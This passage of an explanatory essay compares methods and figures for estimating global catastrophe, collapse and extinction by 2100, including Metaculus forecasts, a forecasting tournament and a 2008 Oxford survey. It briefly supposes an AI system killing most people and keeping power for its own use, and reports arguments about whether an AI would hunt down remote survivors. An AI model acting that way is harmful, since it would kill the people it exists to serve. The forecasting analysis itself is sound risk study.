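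Simon Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox reviewed how researchers estimate such probabilities in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (2020). They wanted researchers to choose their methods more critically and to use structured expert elicitation more, in which a group of experts answers the same carefully defined questions by a fixed procedure. They also recommended attaching a measure of confidence to each probability, so that readers could tell whether it rests on data or is mostly a guess.

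MacAskill, Rees and Diamond each gave a personal judgement about an event that has never happened, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 until then. MacAskill's estimate is the most useful because he gave separate numbers for separate events. It implies that one in ten catastrophes killing billions would end industry everywhere, and better evidence on power grids and on farming in the Southern Hemisphere could raise or lower that share. A single figure of 49 or 50 percent, with no breakdown by cause, is much harder to correct.

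## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and surveys

Groups have also made forecasts for 2100. Individual errors partly cancel out in a group. When the same group answers several related questions, anyone can check whether the answers are consistent, and often they are not.

### The Ragnarök questions

Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018) begins with Tamay's question about a 10 percent fall in population. In October 2024, the median probability of such a fall was 30 percent, with 347 forecasters. By August 2025 the median had risen to 35 percent, though the middle half of forecasts ranged from 10 to 60 percent. It was still 35 percent in late October 2025, with 413 forecasters.

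In the rest of the series, forecasters first estimate the chance that a particular cause was responsible if a global catastrophe has happened. They then estimate the chance that a global catastrophe from that cause becomes a near-extinction. Multiplying these two numbers by the 35 percent chance of a global catastrophe gives the chance of near-extinction from that cause by 2100. For AI, this is 0.35 × 0.25 × 0.30, or 2.6 percent. The AI forecasts in the table date from mid-2026 and most of the others from 2025. The number of forecasters is in brackets where Metaculus lists it.

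| Cause | Chance that it caused the catastrophe | Chance that such a catastrophe becomes a near-extinction | Near-extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 25 percent (468) | 30 percent (329) | 2.6 percent |
| Biotechnology | 23 percent (222) | 7 percent (166) | 0.6 percent |
| Nuclear war | 22 percent (272) | 5 percent (196) | 0.4 percent |
| Other risks | 20.6 percent (33) | 23.9 percent (34) | 1.7 percent |
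| Climate change or geoengineering | 10 percent (283) | 1 percent (194) | 0.04 percent |
| Natural pandemics | 9 percent (77) | 1 percent (18) | 0.03 percent |
| Nanotechnology | 2.5 percent | 49 percent | 0.4 percent |

The chances in the second column add up to 112 percent. If every catastrophe has one main cause, they cannot exceed 100. A pandemic engineered with the help of AI might count under two headings, but a simpler explanation is that different people answered each question. The Metaculus question on AI as a cause had 468 forecasters, while Tamay's question on "other risks" had 33, and the site does not require the seven medians to be consistent with each other. Opinions also vary widely on the more popular questions. The middle half of answers ran from 12 to 38 percent for nuclear war and, among Metaculus forecasters on biotechnology, from 15 to 35 percent.

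Scaling the causes down to 100 percent would fix only part of the problem, since it would lower the last column's total from 5.8 to 5.2 percent. In a question listed beside Metaculus' *If the human population declines to fewer than 100 million* (2020), another 43 forecasters directly estimated a 10 percent chance that a global catastrophe of any kind would become a near-extinction. Applied to the 35 percent chance of a catastrophe, that gives only 3.5 percent. Nearly a third of the column's total comes from "other risks", a category of unnamed causes that about 34 people forecast and that adds more than nuclear war, biotechnology and nanotechnology together.

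The forecast for AI is also unstable. In October 2024, the median answer to Tamay's question on Metaculus was a 68 percent chance that an AI catastrophe would become a near-extinction. About two months later, with only 15 more forecasters, the median was 45 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 13 to 86 percent. The forecast fell to 22 percent by August 2025 and was 30 percent in mid-2026. When answers vary this widely, a few people changing their minds can move the median a long way, so these swings are weak evidence that forecasters learned anything new about the danger.

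Forecasts on different nuclear questions are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus forecasters expect 5 percent of nuclear catastrophes to become near-extinctions, slightly below the 7 percent for biological catastrophes. On another Metaculus question, forecasters gave a 37 percent chance that fewer than 400 million people would be alive 50 years after a war with more than a thousand nuclear detonations. The two groups disagree unless wars that large make up less than about one in seven nuclear catastrophes, or much of the population decline comes after the 25-year limit for near-extinction.

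None of the Ragnarök questions is about the failure of critical systems. The 2020 question about a population below 100 million and Metaculus' *Will human population size recover to 5 billion by 3000CE* are about population regrowth after a catastrophe. On Manifold, a site where members bet on future events, *When will society collapse?* is directly about collapse. Its author defines collapse as a "loss of collective capacity to meet the basic needs of the majority" and offers a choice of dates. The author admits that nobody could settle the bets after a collapse, and only wants to see the "crowd vibe".

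### A range for collapse with survivors

The Metaculus forecasts can still give a rough range for the chance of collapse. The forecast for a global catastrophe is a rough upper limit. The forecast for near-extinction is the lower limit, because critical systems could fail everywhere with far fewer deaths. Subtracting the chance of full extinction from each leaves only the cases with survivors.

Metaculus also calculates forecasts that give more weight to people with good track records. In September 2023 these skill-weighted forecasts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 6.16 percent from AI, 2.86 percent from nuclear war, 1.52 percent each from biotechnology and other risks, 0.62 percent from natural pandemics and 0.02 percent from nanotechnology. Climate change rounded to zero. If the causes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

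1 − (0.9384 × 0.9714 × 0.9848 × 0.9848 × 0.9938 × 0.9998) = 12.2 percent

The same calculation for near-extinction gives about 3.7 percent, almost all of it from AI. The totals originally published with these forecasts were 17 percent and 1.9 percent, but neither total follows from the forecasts. The 1.9 percent matches an earlier set of forecasts from June 2022, so probably nobody updated it, while the 17 percent matches neither set.

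Dropping the assumption of independence could not raise the total much. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be highest, at 12.7 percent, if no two causes ever produced catastrophes in the same future. If catastrophes tend to come together, as when a war leads to the release of an engineered disease, the total is lower and could fall as far as 6.2 percent, the figure for AI alone.

About 1,800 forecasters on jzima's question gave a 1 percent chance of human extinction before 2100 in October 2025. Subtracting that 1 percent from both totals leaves a range of roughly 3 to 11 percent for a global collapse with survivors. MacAskill's 10 percent estimate for a catastrophe that kills billions is near the top of this range, although he was estimating a deadlier event than the loss of a tenth of humanity.

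The true chance of collapse could fall outside the range of 3 to 11 percent. It could be higher because critical systems might fail without killing a tenth of humanity within five years. It could be lower because a near-extinction might not be a collapse, for instance if Australia or New Zealand kept functioning, or if an AI system that killed most people kept the power on for its own use. The subtraction is also rough, because the extinction forecast came from a different group two years later and was not weighted for skill.

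The weighting greatly changes the top of the range. With the ordinary community forecasts, the top would be 34 percent and the bottom would be 2.5 or 4.8 percent, depending on which near-extinction total is used. The skill-weighted figures may be more reliable because they give the most weight to forecasters who have done well on many questions whose answers are now known. But those questions had much nearer deadlines, and nobody knows how well skill at them carries over to forecasts for 2100.

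### Forecasting without a score

Metaculus awards points for accurate forecasts, but nobody who correctly predicts that there will be no catastrophe before 2100 can earn points for it until then. One user joked that the best strategy on a question about human extinction was to give the lowest possible probability, because you would collect the points if humanity survived and nobody would care if it didn't. If people followed this strategy, the forecasts would be too low. Forecasts of a collapse that would destroy Metaculus could be too low for the same reason.

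Forecasters have little to gain from cheating on questions that resolve in 2100, because by then they will almost certainly be dead, or Metaculus will be gone, or the points will no longer matter to them. One rough calculation put the chance that a forecaster would still be around to care at about 1 in 10,000. Even a slight wish to be right should outweigh so small a reward. But the long wait also removes the reward for careful work, and people who are badly wrong will never find out.

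A better defence of Metaculus is that its errors are public. Anyone can add up the forecasts for the seven causes and get 112 percent. A researcher who publishes a single estimate might hold equally inconsistent beliefs and never notice, and neither would readers. So the inconsistencies are a poor reason to prefer one expert's opinion to a forecast from hundreds of people, but they do show that the Metaculus figures could easily be wrong by several percentage points.

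People can be scored earlier if they predict a later forecast. On a question from Metaculus (2018), 145 people gave an 85 percent chance that Metaculus forecasters would still be predicting in 2040 that AI posed a global catastrophic risk. They will get their scores 60 years sooner, but they can score well by correctly predicting what the forecasters of 2040 will think, even if those forecasters are wrong.

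### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute used a similar method in its tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. It involved 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. Each team summarized its main arguments, and the organizers gave prizes for good explanations. For questions beyond 2030, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and the closest predictions scored highest. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, calls this reciprocal scoring.

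The superforecasters' median for a global catastrophe by 2100 was 9 percent. The experts' was 20 percent, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | 9.05 percent | 20 percent |
| Human extinction | 1 percent | 6 percent |
| Global catastrophe from AI | 2.13 percent | 12 percent (AI experts) |
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38 percent | 3 percent (AI experts) |

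Subtracting the median forecast for extinction from the median forecast for catastrophe puts the chance of a catastrophe with survivors at about 8 percent for the superforecasters and 14 percent for the experts. These figures are approximate, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median of the individual forecasters' differences.

The superforecasters' answers are much more consistent with each other than those on Metaculus. They gave 4 percent for nuclear war, 2.13 percent for AI, 1.8 percent for natural and engineered diseases, and 0.05 percent for disasters that humans don't cause, such as asteroid impacts. These add up to about 8 percent, a little less than the 9 percent they gave separately for the total, which leaves room for other causes. They put the total at 0.85 percent by 2030 and 3.85 percent by 2050. This implies a fairly steady risk of a little over 1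 in 1,000 a year, whereas Diamond expects most of the risk to fall in the next few decades.

Some arguments for a low risk of extinction don't imply a low risk of collapse. According to Hadshar, participants pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to go to the great effort of killing them. This is a reason to expect more survivors after an AI catastrophe, but not to expect cities to keep their power and water.

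Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments. If the groups had disagreed mainly because each lacked the other's information, the gap should have narrowed. Karger and colleagues think the result makes more sense if people were looking for evidence to confirm what they already believed.

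The reciprocal scores support the lower estimates less than they first appear to. Superforecasters scored better than experts, and within both groups people with higher scores gave lower risks. But the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. As Hadshar notes, they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may already have known each other's opinions.

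By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts working in their own fields. Accuracy on these questions also had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risk, so the results give no reason to choose 9 percent over 20 percent. Individual participants did far better than a sample of the educated public but no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that current trends would continue. The participants' median was much more accurate than the typical individual, which gives some support for using medians in the long-range forecasts too.

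Superforecasters predicted AI progress less accurately than experts did. Across four tests, they gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, while experts gave them 24.6 percent. For instance, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely by then. The superforecasters made all their forecasts before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

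In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who took part raised their median forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225 percent to 1 percent when they supposed that AI able to fully replace human labour would exist by 2070. If their forecast for a global catastrophe from AI rose by the same factor, it would go from about 2 percent to 9 percent, and their total for all causes would be around 16 percent, closing most of the gap with the experts. Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies to catastrophes as to extinction. The Institute plans further tournaments, and the next group of questions from 2022 will have answers in 2030.

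### The 2008 Oxford survey

The 19 percent median for human extinction that Thorstad quotes comes from a much less formal exercise. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, collected best guesses about disasters before 2100 from people at a conference on catastrophic risk in Oxford. The answers about a billion or more deaths are more relevant to collapse:

| Cause of at least a billion deaths before 2100 | Median |
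|---|---|
| All wars, including nuclear and civil wars | 30 percent |
| All nuclear wars | 10 percent |
| The worst engineered pandemic | 10 percent |
| Weapons made with molecular nanotechnology | 10 percent |
| Superintelligent AI | 5 percent |
| The worst natural pandemic | 5 percent |
| The worst nanotechnology accident | 1 percent |
| All nuclear terrorism | 1 percent |

The survey had no question about a billion deaths from any cause. The total probability should be at least 30 percent, the estimate for wars alone. Treating the causes as independent and counting nuclear wars only once gives about 50 percent, although nanotechnology weapons might also overlap with war. Even 30 percent is three times MacAskill's estimate for a catastrophe with billions dead. Part of the difference is that the survey set no time limit within which the deaths had to occur. Two wars 30 years apart that killed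 500 million people each would count, and civilization might survive both.

The median estimate for AI was 5 percent both for a billion deaths and for extinction. Taken literally, this implies almost no chance of an AI disaster that kills a billion people but leaves survivors. Metaculus forecasters now think most AI catastrophes would not cause even near-extinction.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They did not give the number of respondents. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned of unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an event more likely after seeing it broken into specific cases. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes may also worry about them more than other experts do.

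All these groups except the tournament's experts can be compared on the chance that nuclear war kills roughly a tenth of humanity by 2100, though their definitions and periods differ slightly. The conference estimate was 10 percent for a billion deaths, about 12 percent of the world's population today. The Metaculus community's forecasts imply nearly 8 percent, the superforecasters gave 4 percent, and the skill-weighted Metaculus forecast was just under 3 percent. The differences in definition and period could explain some of this spread, but probably not all of it, since the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest.
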